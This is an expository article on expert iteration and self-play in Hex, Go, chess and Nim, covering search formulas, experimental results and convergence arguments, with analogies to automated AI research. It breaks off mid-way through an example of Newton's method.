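# Expert iteration and self-play as a model of compounding research efficiency

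## The training loop and the question it raises about research

Expert iteration is a way of training a computer program to make good choices, mainly in board games such as Go, chess and Hex. It combines a neural network, which quickly suggests promising moves, with a slower search, which examines what could follow from those moves before choosing one. The search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone, so the network trains on the search's choices until it makes similar ones without searching. The improved network then guides the next search, which starts from better suggestions and finds better moves again. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by repeating this loop many times on games against itself.

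Choosing experiments is somewhat like choosing moves in a game. A researcher, human or machine, decides what to try next based on earlier results, and a good choice can save a great deal of computing. Some researchers therefore expect automated AI research to run a similar loop, in which the results of each round of experiments improve the choice of the next and each hour of computing yields more than the one before. Others doubt it, because research has no fixed goal or stable rules. Part of the disagreement is mathematical, since a loop can improve its own output on every turn and still approach a limit it cannot pass.

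### The parts of the loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, which has 361 points at the standard size, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability. In a Go program, the policy is a neural network that takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move, perhaps 50 per cent for one point, 10 per cent for another and very little for each of the rest. A *value function* estimates how well things will turn out from a given position. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) defines it as the average reward from that position onwards when a particular policy does the playing, so the same position can have a higher value under a strong policy than under a weak one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement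 Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero uses a single network to produce both the move probabilities and a number for the expected result, which together guide its search.

*Search* means looking ahead through possible actions and their consequences before choosing one. No computer can follow every line in Go, where a game may run to 300 moves with hundreds of options at many of them. The policy reduces the number of moves to follow, and the value function estimates the outcome so that the search can stop well before the end of the game. Suppose the search follows 1,600 continuations from the position above. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports using that number for each move of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Early on, most continuations begin with the 50 per cent move. If the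 positions that follow look poor, the search turns to other moves, and by the end 1,200 continuations may have begun with the move to which the network gave only 10 per cent. The program plays that move. It also stores the proportions, including 75 per cent for the move it played, and training shifts the network's probabilities towards them.

Anthony, Tian and Barber call the search the *expert* and the network the *apprentice*. The expert is slow and works out strong play for one position at a time. The apprentice generalises from the expert's play to positions that have not been searched, and it responds almost instantly. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) divides the work the same way for language models. Human players do something similar when they use intuition to choose a few lines to analyse and improve that intuition through long analysis.

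Imitation matters because it lets the network predict quickly what previously took a slow search to find. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), an interview with a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher, Jang gives the example of 1,000 search steps per move. Once the network has learned to predict what those steps found, it starts roughly where the old network ended after 1,000 steps, and the next 1,000 improve play further.

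The training positions come from *self-play*, in which the program plays both sides of a game and searches at every move. The policy then learns to match the share of the search that each move received, and the value function learns to predict the winner.

The standard measure of strength in such games is the *Elo* scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In the usual formula, a player rated *d* points higher wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. Only differences count, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes nothing. Every 120 points or so doubles the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so a straight rising line on an Elo chart means that those odds double at regular intervals.

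### From moves to experiments

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes machine-learning research as a cycle of changing code, launching experiments, reading the results and choosing the next move. A researcher's initial sense of which experiments to try corresponds to the policy. A forecast of an experiment's result corresponds to the value function and saves work in a similar way. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models design experiments, that a researcher who can predict an outcome need not run the experiment and can save the computing power for trials whose outcome is uncertain. Search corresponds to the slower process of thinking through several candidates and running the best of them. Imitation corresponds to a person remembering what worked, or to further training a model on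 the record of past experiments.

Skill at these choices is usually called *research taste*, which covers choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure it in language models, separates strategic taste from tactical taste. Strategic taste is skill at choosing which problem to take up and which anomaly to investigate. Tactical taste is skill at designing an experiment that distinguishes between two hypotheses and interpreting an ambiguous result. A Go program needs only tactical taste, because its goal is always to win. TasteVal also gives its researchers a problem and measures how they go about solving it, so a high score doesn't show whether they would have picked a problem worth solving.

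Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by the *compute multiplier*, the factor by which a researcher or a method reduces the computing needed to reach a given result. If an expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach some score and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The figure holds only for a particular set of tasks, a particular budget and a particular expert. It also applies only to experiments run one after another on the same machine, so a multiplier of 2 means half the time on that machine, not half as many machines. This matters for loops because a longer run gives a researcher more rounds in which to learn from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments within each round.

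A game simulator also takes far less computing time than a laboratory of this kind, and its results are more exact. AlphaGo Zero's search took about 0.4 seconds per move, whereas one attempt at a TasteVal problem may use 40 hours of a high-end processor, and rerunning the same experiment can give a different score.

Training methods and researchers can both have compute multipliers, and the two are easy to confuse. A training method with a multiplier of 2 halves the compute needed to produce a model of a given quality, while a researcher with a multiplier of 2 halves the compute needed to find such methods. A laboratory could keep finding compute-saving methods for years without getting any better at finding them. Research forms a loop like the one in expert iteration only if the results of experiments also raise the researcher's multiplier. The case for runaway growth also requires that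 each doubling of taste be no harder than the last.

### Three shapes of gain

Suppose that the first turn of some loop doubles what a unit of computing yields. What happens next can take very different courses.

A one-off gain doesn't compound. A team that stops running redundant experiments may halve its computing bill permanently, but the change doesn't help it find another saving of that size.

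Gains converge when they shrink quickly enough each round that their product approaches a limit. If successive rounds bring gains of 2x, 1.5x, 1.25x and 1.125x, with the amount above 1x halving each time, the total climbs to 3x, then 3.75x, then 4.2x, and never passes about 4.8x however long the loop runs. Every round is still an improvement, so an observer who checked only whether the loop was making progress would always find that it was.

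Gains compound when each one makes the next gain of the same proportional size no harder to get. If the first round doubles the total, each later round doubles it again, giving 2x, 4x, 8x, 16x.

| Rounds completed | One-off gain | Converging gains | Compounding gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 2 | 2x | 3x | 4x |
| 3 | 2x | 3.75x | 8x |
| 4 | 2x | 4.2x | 16x |
| 10 | 2x | 4.8x | 1,024x |

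The three columns agree after one round, so a single before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish them. Evidence for compounding has to come from several successive rounds, all measured the same way. Even several equal doublings may be the early part of a curve that flattens later.

Gains that shrink each round can still compound without limit if they shrink slowly enough. For example, rounds of 2x, 1.5x, 1.33x and 1.25x, in which the part above 1x falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, multiply to 5x. If the pattern continues, the total reaches 11x after ten rounds and keeps growing without limit. Gains on the Elo scale add instead of multiplying, but whether they reach a ceiling also depends on how fast they shrink. Steps of 120, 60, 30, 15 and so on never total more than 240 points, while a steady 120 points a round has no upper limit.

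All these totals assume that separate gains multiply. Jang doubts that compute multipliers from different methods do so in practice, because the methods are partly redundant and their benefits overlap. Two techniques that each halve the compute needed for a training run may together save much less than three quarters of it. A list of large multipliers is therefore weaker evidence of compounding than a measurement of the whole system after each round.

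### Four conditions behind the game loop

In board games, the loop depends on four conditions: the program has the complete rules, which do not change; a fixed objective scores every outcome; an improvement step beats the current policy; and practice gets harder as the learner improves. These conditions are not guaranteed in other kinds of learning, and research may meet only some of them.

AlphaGo Zero started with no examples of human play, but Silver and colleagues state that it had perfect knowledge of the rules of Go and used them in its search to generate the position that follows each sequence of moves. The search therefore always produced the correct future positions, although the network could misjudge them. The rules also stayed the same throughout training, so what the network learned early did not go out of date. In research, by contrast, the predicted result of an experiment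 may be wrong, and a training trick that works on small models may fail on large ones.

With a fixed objective, an *evaluator*, meaning whatever scores the loop's output, can score any outcome. Even in Go, the designers had to choose rules that made this possible. Human players often stop early and agree on who owns which territory, and their scoring rules are not well defined if a game ends before the boundaries are clear. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final board without judgement. Research has local evaluators of this sort, such as a model's accuracy on data held back from training. The harder case is what Jang and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, call the outer loop, which checks whether the local improvements add up to what people wanted. Patel worries that people improve what they can measure, while the broad ability to do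 useful work is hard to measure.

The loop's improvement step produces better choices than the current policy makes alone. In games this step is search, which usually beats the bare network but is not guaranteed to. Jang gives an example of how it can fail. If programs in self-play always resign lost games early, the network sees few finished endgames and its value estimates there become inaccurate. The search uses those estimates, so it can end with a worse choice than the network's first guess. Too few search steps can have the same effect. Anthony and colleagues note that the expert's lead over the apprentice sets an upper bound on what the new apprentice can gain in a round, and the quality of the imitation determines how much of that lead it captures. If the lead narrows as the apprentice improves, the possible gain from each round shrinks too. In research, the corresponding step would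 have to turn more thought or more experiments into reliably better choices, and keep doing so after the researcher has become good.

Self-play supplies suitable practice almost automatically. The opponent is the program itself, so it improves exactly as fast as the learner does and is never far too strong or too weak. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how the quality of the self-play games rises with each round and leads to more accurate networks. Games between equals are also more informative, because their results are the hardest to predict. Nothing in research provides this kind of practice automatically. Somebody has to find problems that are just within reach, and a researcher who keeps working on one fixed benchmark runs out of them, because further trials yield little information once a method scores near the maximum.

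## Expert iteration in the board game Hex, 2017

Anthony and colleagues named expert iteration in 2017 and tested it on Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the north edge to the south edge, and White the west edge to the east. Only one of them can succeed, so a program can score any finished game without judgement. The order of moves doesn't affect the result, so a computer can play out games very quickly. All the experiments used a 9x9 board. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently on the same principle, used about 100,000 times as much computation in training. The Hex project was small enough for a university group to run, and the researchers measured the parts of the loop separately.

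### One round of the algorithm

Each round has four steps.

1. The apprentice plays games against itself without searching, and the program takes one position from each game. Positions from the same game resemble one another, so taking many from each would add little.
2. The expert searches each of these positions, with 10,000 simulated continuations per position, and records how it divided them among the legal moves.
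3. A neural network trains to predict those records from the positions alone. This network is the new apprentice.
4. The program builds a new expert by letting the new apprentice guide the search.

The first round needs an expert before any apprentice exists, so Anthony and colleagues used a search with no network, which already plays Hex reasonably well. They say that starting this way saves computation but is not required.

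Nearly all the running time goes into the second step, because searching a position takes orders of magnitude longer than training on it. Starting each round with an empty dataset is therefore wasteful. A *batch* version of the algorithm made 243,000 new expert moves in each of three rounds and discarded the old ones. An *online* version made 24,300 moves per round and trained on the most recent 243,000. The online version improved substantially faster, because the search used each improvement in the apprentice sooner. A variant that kept all its data and enlarged the dataset by 10 per cent a round did slightly better.

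### Monte Carlo tree search

The expert is a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which judges a move by simulating many continuations and averaging their results. It stores the positions it has visited as a tree. The current position is the root, and each branch is a move leading to another position. Every simulation goes through the same steps:

- *Selection.* Starting at the root, the program follows branches already in the tree, and at each position it takes the move with the highest score.
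- *Expansion.* When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
- *Evaluation.* It estimates who will win from there. The simplest way is a *rollout*, in which both sides play random moves until the game ends. A value function can replace the rollout or be averaged with it.
- *Backup.* It adds the result to the totals of every move along the path, counting a win for one player as a loss for the other.

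When the simulations run out, the program plays the move that it explored most. The choice of score in the selection step determines where the simulations go. Anthony and colleagues used this formula:

score(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) / *n*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · √( ln *n*(*s*) / *n*(*s*, *a*) ) + *w* · π(*a*|*s*) / ( *n*(*s*, *a*) + 1 )

Here *s* is a position and *a* is a move. The count *n*(*s*) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number that then played the move. The total *r*(*s*, *a*) is the sum of those simulations' results, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the first term is the move's average result so far. The second term is larger for moves that the search has tried relatively rarely, and the constant *c* sets its weight. The second term is infinite for a move with no visits, so the search must try every move at the root at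 least once. The first two terms are the standard formula for plain tree search.

The third term brings in the apprentice. π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the network gives the move, and *w* is the weight of its advice. The term shrinks as visits accumulate, so the network directs the early simulations and the results direct the later ones. Anthony and colleagues found that a weight of 100 worked well. With that weight, a move to which the network gives probability 0.5 has a bonus of 25 after one visit, which swamps any difference in results, and a bonus of only 0.05 after 1,000 visits. (Their program also used a shortcut that credits a move when it appears later in a simulation, since a good cell in Hex is often good at any point.)

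### Three moves and ten simulations

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the apprentice gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but C is the best move. The example uses *c* = 0.05, the value in the network-guided Hex search. It sets the weight *w* to 1 because it has ten simulations instead of 10,000. The results are invented.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Result |
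|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | untried | A | win |
| 2 | – | untried | untried | B | loss |
| 3 | – | – | untried | C | win |
| 4 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 1.15 | A | loss |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 1.16 | C | win |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 1.11 | C | loss |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.76 | C | win |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.82 | C | win |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.87 | C | win |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.89 | C | loss |

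After three simulations, A and C have each won their only game. The network's bonus is 0.25 for A and 0.10 for C, so the fourth simulation goes to A. A loses that game and its average drops to 0.5, so C now has the highest score. A loss in simulation 6 brings C's score close to A's, but C's stays slightly higher, and the gap then widens. The final visit counts are 2 for A, 1 for B and 7 for C.

Dividing by ten gives the training target of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The network learns by reducing −Σ (*n*(*s*, *a*) / *n*(*s*)) · ln π(*a*|*s*), summed over the moves. This is 1.39 for the old probabilities and reaches its minimum, 0.80, when the network's probabilities equal the target. If training reaches that minimum, the next search of this position starts with C at 0.7. It can then use its simulations to explore what follows C, whereas the previous search needed some of them to identify C as a promising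 move.

A simpler target would be the chosen move alone, which would push the network towards giving C a probability of 1. This discards information when two moves are nearly equal. If one move receives 5,100 of 10,000 visits and another 4,900, the simpler target gives the second a probability of 0. The discarded information matters in expert iteration because the next search uses the probabilities of all the moves, including those the last expert did not play.

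### What the Hex experiments measured

Anthony and colleagues trained two networks on the same 100,000 searched positions, one on the search's chosen moves and the other on its visit counts. The networks failed to predict the chosen move at similar rates, 47.0 per cent for the first and 47.7 per cent for the second. However, the network trained on visit counts was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger in play, which corresponds to winning about 57 per cent of games, because its mistakes were less harmful.

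They then added three more batches of 100,000 positions, taken from the apprentice network's own games so that it practised on the kinds of position it reached. This raised its rating by a further 120 Elo. Choosing each move with a single pass through the network and no search, it won 87 of 162 games against the plain 10,000-simulation search it had imitated, so the two were roughly equal in strength.

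Putting this network back into the search produced the largest gain in the paper. The network-guided search won 97 per cent of its games against the plain search. Using the network halved the search's speed, so the natural comparison is with a plain search given twice as many simulations, which won only 56 per cent of its games against the original. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of about 600 and 40 points.

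To test whether further rounds would keep improving the network, Anthony and colleagues started from the best imitation network and compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a method that uses no search and makes a network more likely to repeat the moves of games it won. Over five training runs of each, expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner, its networks improved at every round, and its results varied little between runs. They attribute this stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move, so its plans are not tailored to one opponent.

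In a longer run they added a value function, estimated from games played by the apprentice because playing enough games with the slow expert was far beyond their budget. They trained a policy network alone on about 550,000 searched positions, then continued with a combined policy and value network for another 7.4 million. The combined version clearly outperformed a policy-only run of equal length. Later apprentices, choosing moves without any search, comfortably beat earlier experts that used an older network with 10,000 search simulations, so the training had gone well beyond imitating the first expert.

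As an outside benchmark, the learned program played MoHex, a hand-built program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex uses a theorem prover to rule out provably inferior moves, whereas the learned program was given only the rules. With 10,000 simulations each, the learned program won 75.3 per cent of the games. It won 59.3 per cent when MoHex had 100,000 simulations, and 55.6 per cent when MoHex had four seconds a move and its endgame solver, which made MoHex more than six times slower than the learned program.

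The opponent was MoHex 1.0, although an earlier version of the paper mistakenly named the stronger MoHex 2.0. Version 2.0 is about 250 Elo stronger on an 11x11 board and usually a little less than that on smaller ones. Winning 75.3 per cent of games corresponds to a lead of about 190 Elo, so the results do not establish that the learned program would have beaten the newer version. The results also do not cover larger boards, which tournaments normally use. Anthony and colleagues noted, though, that the training curves had not levelled off when the run ended.

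### What sets the pace

If the expert is *g* Elo points stronger than the apprentice and the next apprentice closes a fraction *k* of that gap, the apprentice improves by *k* × *g* points in that round. With a gap of 400 points and a fraction of three quarters, it improves by 300. A better expert raises *g*, while a larger network or more data raises *k*. Progress stays steady only if the improved apprentice produces an expert that is again 400 points stronger.

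In Hex, tree search improved a network's play less as training progressed. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) took networks from three stages of a training run on the 9x9 board and played each one against the same network assisted by 800 simulations of tree search. Search added 481 Elo at epoch 10, 244 at epoch 230 and 171 at epoch 450, the last in the run, each with a margin of error of about 30 points. The networks had been trained with a variant that adjusts a copy of the network during search instead of storing a tree, and the gain from that method fell similarly, from 466 to 198 to 166.

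This is partly the pattern of converging gains. Perfect play puts a ceiling on strength, and researchers have already solved the 9x9 game, meaning a program can play it without error from the opening position. As the network approaches that ceiling, the search has fewer mistakes to correct. But 171 points is still a large advantage, and the trained programs were improving when the run stopped.

The same experiments also showed how much the quality of the expert matters over many rounds. The training runs used three different experts: ordinary tree search, the variant described above, and a simpler search that never adjusts its simulations based on their results. Tested on identical networks, the variant was on average only about 65 Elo stronger than the simple search. By the end of training, the program that had learned from the variant beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273, while the program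 that had learned from the simple search lost to it by 540 to 108. The gap between the two programs had grown to about 335 Elo because each slightly better round of teaching gave the next round a better starting point.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on Hex boards from 3x3 to 9x9. The best programs matched MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9x9. On the 9x9 board, the fastest run came within 50 Elo of perfect play in about three hours on a single graphics card. As each run used more computation, its strength stayed near random play at first, then climbed steeply, then levelled off.

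The steep middle part of the curve is the closest thing in Hex to sustained gains. Taking the best result at each level of computation, Jones found that every tenfold increase added about 500 Elo. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of their games, or odds of two to one, so the odds of winning grew roughly in proportion to computation. Each doubling of the odds therefore required about as much additional computation as all the training before it. On an Elo chart with computation on a logarithmic scale, this is a straight rising line that looks like compounding, but on an ordinary scale the line flattens as computation grows.

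A program could also trade training computation for search during play. With ten times as much training, it reached the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. The computation needed for perfect play increased by a factor of seven with each step up in board size.

### When search fails to improve the policy

All of this depends on the search being better than the network. That is a safe assumption with 10,000 simulations and 81 cells, but it can fail when simulations are scarce. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with the same starting probabilities as the worked example above, in which C always wins and A and B always lose. Playing directly from the network's probabilities wins 20 per cent of the time. If the program instead uses two simulations to examine the two most probable moves, A and B, it finds that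 both lose and plays one of them, so it never wins. If the network then trains on that choice, it learns to play C even less often.

The search used in Hex in 2017 avoids this by trying every move at the root, but that takes at least as many simulations as there are moves. AlphaZero's formula has no such requirement and may leave some moves unvisited. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities, which sometimes leads it to a neglected move but can also make a good policy worse. Danihelka and colleagues tested MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving its rules, on 9x9 Go and found that it failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move.

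Their remedy changes how the search picks its candidates. For each move, the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the network's probability. The move with the highest sum is a random draw from the network's policy, and the moves with the next highest sums fill the remaining places on the list. After evaluating the candidates, the program adds to each sum a term that rises with the move's estimated value, and plays the move with the highest total. If the estimates are correct, this move is at least as good as the policy's own draw, so on average the program chooses at least as well as the policy. In the three-move example, two candidates drawn this way include C about 49 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent probability the network gives it. With this change MuZero learned 9x9 Go from as few as two simulations per move. At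 400 simulations on the full-size board, where the original method already works well, the new method matched or exceeded it.

How much search helps also depends on the game. In tests reported in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), longer searches improved MuZero's play much more in Go than in the video game Ms. Pacman.

More search can make decisions worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proved this for artificial games in which a single wrong move by the winning side always gives the opponent a win. A search that explores too evenly averages over deeper and deeper positions, where the proportion of wins below a good move comes to resemble the proportion below a bad one. The search then becomes less able to tell the moves apart, even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. The proof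 requires an exploration constant of over 200,000 for a search of 10,000 positions, whereas the network-guided Hex search used 0.05. Their experiments suggest that the effect also appears in a range of artificial games outside the conditions of the proof. Earlier research on a different kind of search found the effect to be uncommon in real games, though it does occur in some chess positions.

A bad value function or a confident but mistaken policy is a more practical danger. Zhou and Riis (2022) demonstrated both in *Impartial Games*, using an AlphaZero-style program for Nim. Players of Nim take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play follows a simple rule. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of ones. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for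 instance, removing the whole heap of 9 makes every count even and so wins. Nim is hard for a neural network because a single counter anywhere on the board can change which player is winning, so knowing only part of the position doesn't help it predict the winner.

With five heaps, the value network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones with about 90 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy passed 60 per cent with six heaps and hovered around 50 per cent with seven, no better than guessing, although the seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions. The policy network's top choice was also close to random with seven heaps. Zhou and Riis then let the trained program search the seven-heap opening position with more than four million simulations. None of the three winning moves received more than about 1 per cent of the visits, because the value network rated every outcome as roughly even and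 so gave the search no guidance.

The five-heap program had a different weakness. In one position with a single winning move, the policy network put 97.4 per cent of its probability on a losing move. The value network correctly evaluated that move as losing, yet after more than four million simulations the search had visited the winning move only about nine times. In a six-heap position the policy network also gave the highest probability to a wrong move, but only 47.4 per cent. Because the policy left more probability on other moves, the search could correct the mistake, giving the winning move more than half of its visits by 65,536 simulations and 99 per cent by four million.

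Zhou and Riis ran two controls to find out which part of the loop was at fault. First, they replaced the networks with lookup tables that store a separate entry for every position. On five heaps, the tables chose the right move about twice as often as the policy network had. Then they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps, which removes the need for the counting rule. The unmodified program found the best strategy within ten rounds of training. Both results suggest that the apprentice network was at fault. The search found good moves in some positions, but the network could not turn them into a general rule, so it guided the next search poorly. The evidence comes from one small network design, and Zhou and Riis acknowledge that their implementation's poor performance does not prove a flaw in the method.

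The program's Elo rating hid much of this. Zhou and Riis rated each new version by playing it against all its predecessors, and even in the seven-heap game the rating rose for about 420 rounds before it stalled. The program was learning to beat earlier versions of itself while its judgement of positions stayed near chance. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Riis concludes that strong performance alone does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. The researchers could detect the problem only because a formula gives the right move in every Nim position.

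## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: fast gains towards a ceiling

In 2017 DeepMind ran a loop like the one in Hex on full-size Go, with far more hardware. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, and after 36 hours of training it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. AlphaZero then used almost the same algorithm to learn chess and shogi as well. In each case the program improved very fast at first and then more slowly.

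### What changed at scale

The earlier AlphaGo programs began by learning from human games. They had separate policy and value networks, and they evaluated a new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout played by a fast, simple policy. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the rollouts and merged the two networks into one. Its search evaluated new positions using only the network's value estimate.

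Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the new network design by training four networks on the same self-play games. A residual design, in which layers pass their input forward along with their output, added over 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. Researchers, rather than the self-play loop, found both improvements, and each was a one-off gain.

AlphaGo Zero adds noise at the root of the search so that the search doesn't ignore good moves with very low network probabilities. It replaces each root move's probability *p* with 0.75*p* + 0.25η, where the η are random numbers that sum to 1, with most of the total on a handful of moves. A move with a network probability of 0.001 and an η of 0.2 starts the search at about 0.05. The search then tries the move in some simulations and can still reject it. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program also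 chooses moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that the games differ.

AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network before using it to generate training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and had to win more than 55 per cent to replace it. Winning 55 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo, and an equally strong network would pass by luck only about 2 per cent of the time. AlphaZero dropped the test and always generated games with the latest network. It still won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so the test was evidently not necessary to reach that level. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the test, because AlphaZero differed in other ways. For example, it did not use the symmetries of the Go board, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight times as much data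 from each game.

### Training time, games and strength

The figures for AlphaZero in the table come from the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues.

| | AlphaGo Zero, shorter run | AlphaGo Zero, longer run | AlphaZero, Go | AlphaZero, chess | AlphaZero, shogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days | 34 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million | 21 million | 44 million | 24 million |
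| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |

Training time in hours is a poor measure of how much computing the runs used. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version that Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in December 2018, gives 13 days for the Go run instead of 34 hours, with the same number of training steps but a quarter as many chips for training the network. It also reports that repeated runs reached similar strength.

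After the 40-day run, DeepMind held a tournament between its Go programs at five seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but started from human games, had 4,858, and AlphaGo Lee had 3,739. The difference between the top two ratings predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win 87 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. In a separate 100-game match with two hours of thinking time, it won 89.

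The tournament also included AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search, choosing its most probable move. Its rating was 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Search added 2,130 points, even after 40 days of training the network to imitate it. In the Hex experiments, the gain from search had fallen to 171 points by the end. The comparison with Hex exaggerates the difference, because five seconds allows about 20,000 simulations at AlphaGo Zero's usual speed, more than ten times the search that the network learned from. Even so, search could clearly still correct the network's mistakes, and the network had learned only a small part of what search could find.

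### The shape of the curve

AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run had about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games each, and Silver and Hassabis describe the gain from each round as small. Progress was smooth, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had suggested self-play might cause. In the published charts, its playing strength climbs steeply at first and then more gradually.

The milestones show the same slowdown. In the 2018 Go run, AlphaZero started from random moves and passed AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten a world champion, after 74,000 of its 700,000 training steps, about a tenth of the run. By the end it was winning 61 per cent of its games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, a lead of about 80 Elo points. The three-day program had beaten AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, which suggests a lead of at least 600 points. The last nine tenths of training therefore added hundreds of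 points, a smaller gain than the first tenth had produced.

AlphaGo Zero's two runs allow a rougher estimate. The shorter run passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and the longer run ended about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee after 40 days. The longer run took 27 times as long, so each tenfold increase in training time added about 1,000 points. The gain from each tenfold increase in computation was smaller, because the longer run also used a network twice as deep.

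The bend means that each doubling of the odds against a fixed opponent took longer than the one before. Early progress was fast partly because the early programs were so weak. A player that has just learned to capture stones will beat a random one nearly every time.

### Why the loop has somewhere to stop

Go has a best possible policy because the game is finite and its rules and objective never change. A short argument shows why a loop of this kind should move towards it. Suppose first that the opponent always plays the same way. Let V_μ(*s*) be the average result when a policy μ plays on from position *s*. Define a new policy ν that always makes the move leading to the position with the highest V_μ.

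1. If ν makes one move and μ plays the rest of the game, the average result is at least V_μ(*s*), because ν had μ's own move among its options and chose the best.
2. The same reasoning applies at the player's next turn, so using ν for two moves is at least as good as using it for one.
3. Continuing to the end of the game gives V_ν(*s*) ≥ V_μ(*s*) in every position.

This is the policy improvement theorem. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, ν is strictly better than μ somewhere unless μ was already optimal. Repeating the step is called *policy iteration*. A finite game has a finite number of policies, and the process can never return to one it has improved on, so it has to stop. It stops when the value of each position equals the value of the best position the player can reach from it, which is the *Bellman equation*.

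In self-play the opponent changes too, so a policy that does better against the old opponent may do worse against the new one. The exact version of the loop would still converge, because it learns the game from the end backwards. After one round, both players make the right choice in every position that is one move from the end. After two rounds, they do so in positions two moves from the end, and so on. AlphaGo Zero cut off every game at 722 moves, so the exact loop would play perfectly after at most 722 rounds, and further rounds would change nothing.

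No real program can do this, because the argument requires an exact value for every position, and Go has about 10^172 positions. Even if all 29 million games in the 40-day run had lasted the full 722 moves, they would have contained only about 21 billion positions, so the network has to generalise to the rest.

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as *approximate* policy iteration. The search produces a stronger policy, and training then fits the network to that policy as closely as it can, but some strength is lost. The loop stalls when fitting loses as much strength as the search adds, which may happen far below perfect play. In Nim, it stalled while the network's evaluation of positions was still near chance. A larger network can raise this ceiling, but only up to perfect play.

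#### Lookahead as a Newton step

In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas explains why a single round of lookahead can help so much by treating it as one step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess and uses the tangent's solution as the next guess. Starting from 1, it estimates the square root of 2 as 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216. The error falls from 0.41 to 0.09, 0.002 and 0.000002.

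A game with one repeated decision shows the connection. On each turn, a player can take 1 point with a 50 per cent chance that the game continues, or 0.4 of a point with a 90 per cent chance. Always taking the full point is worth 2 points on average, and always taking the smaller amount is worth 4. The best achievable value *V* satisfies

*V* = max(1 + 0.5*V*, 0.4 + 0.9*V*).

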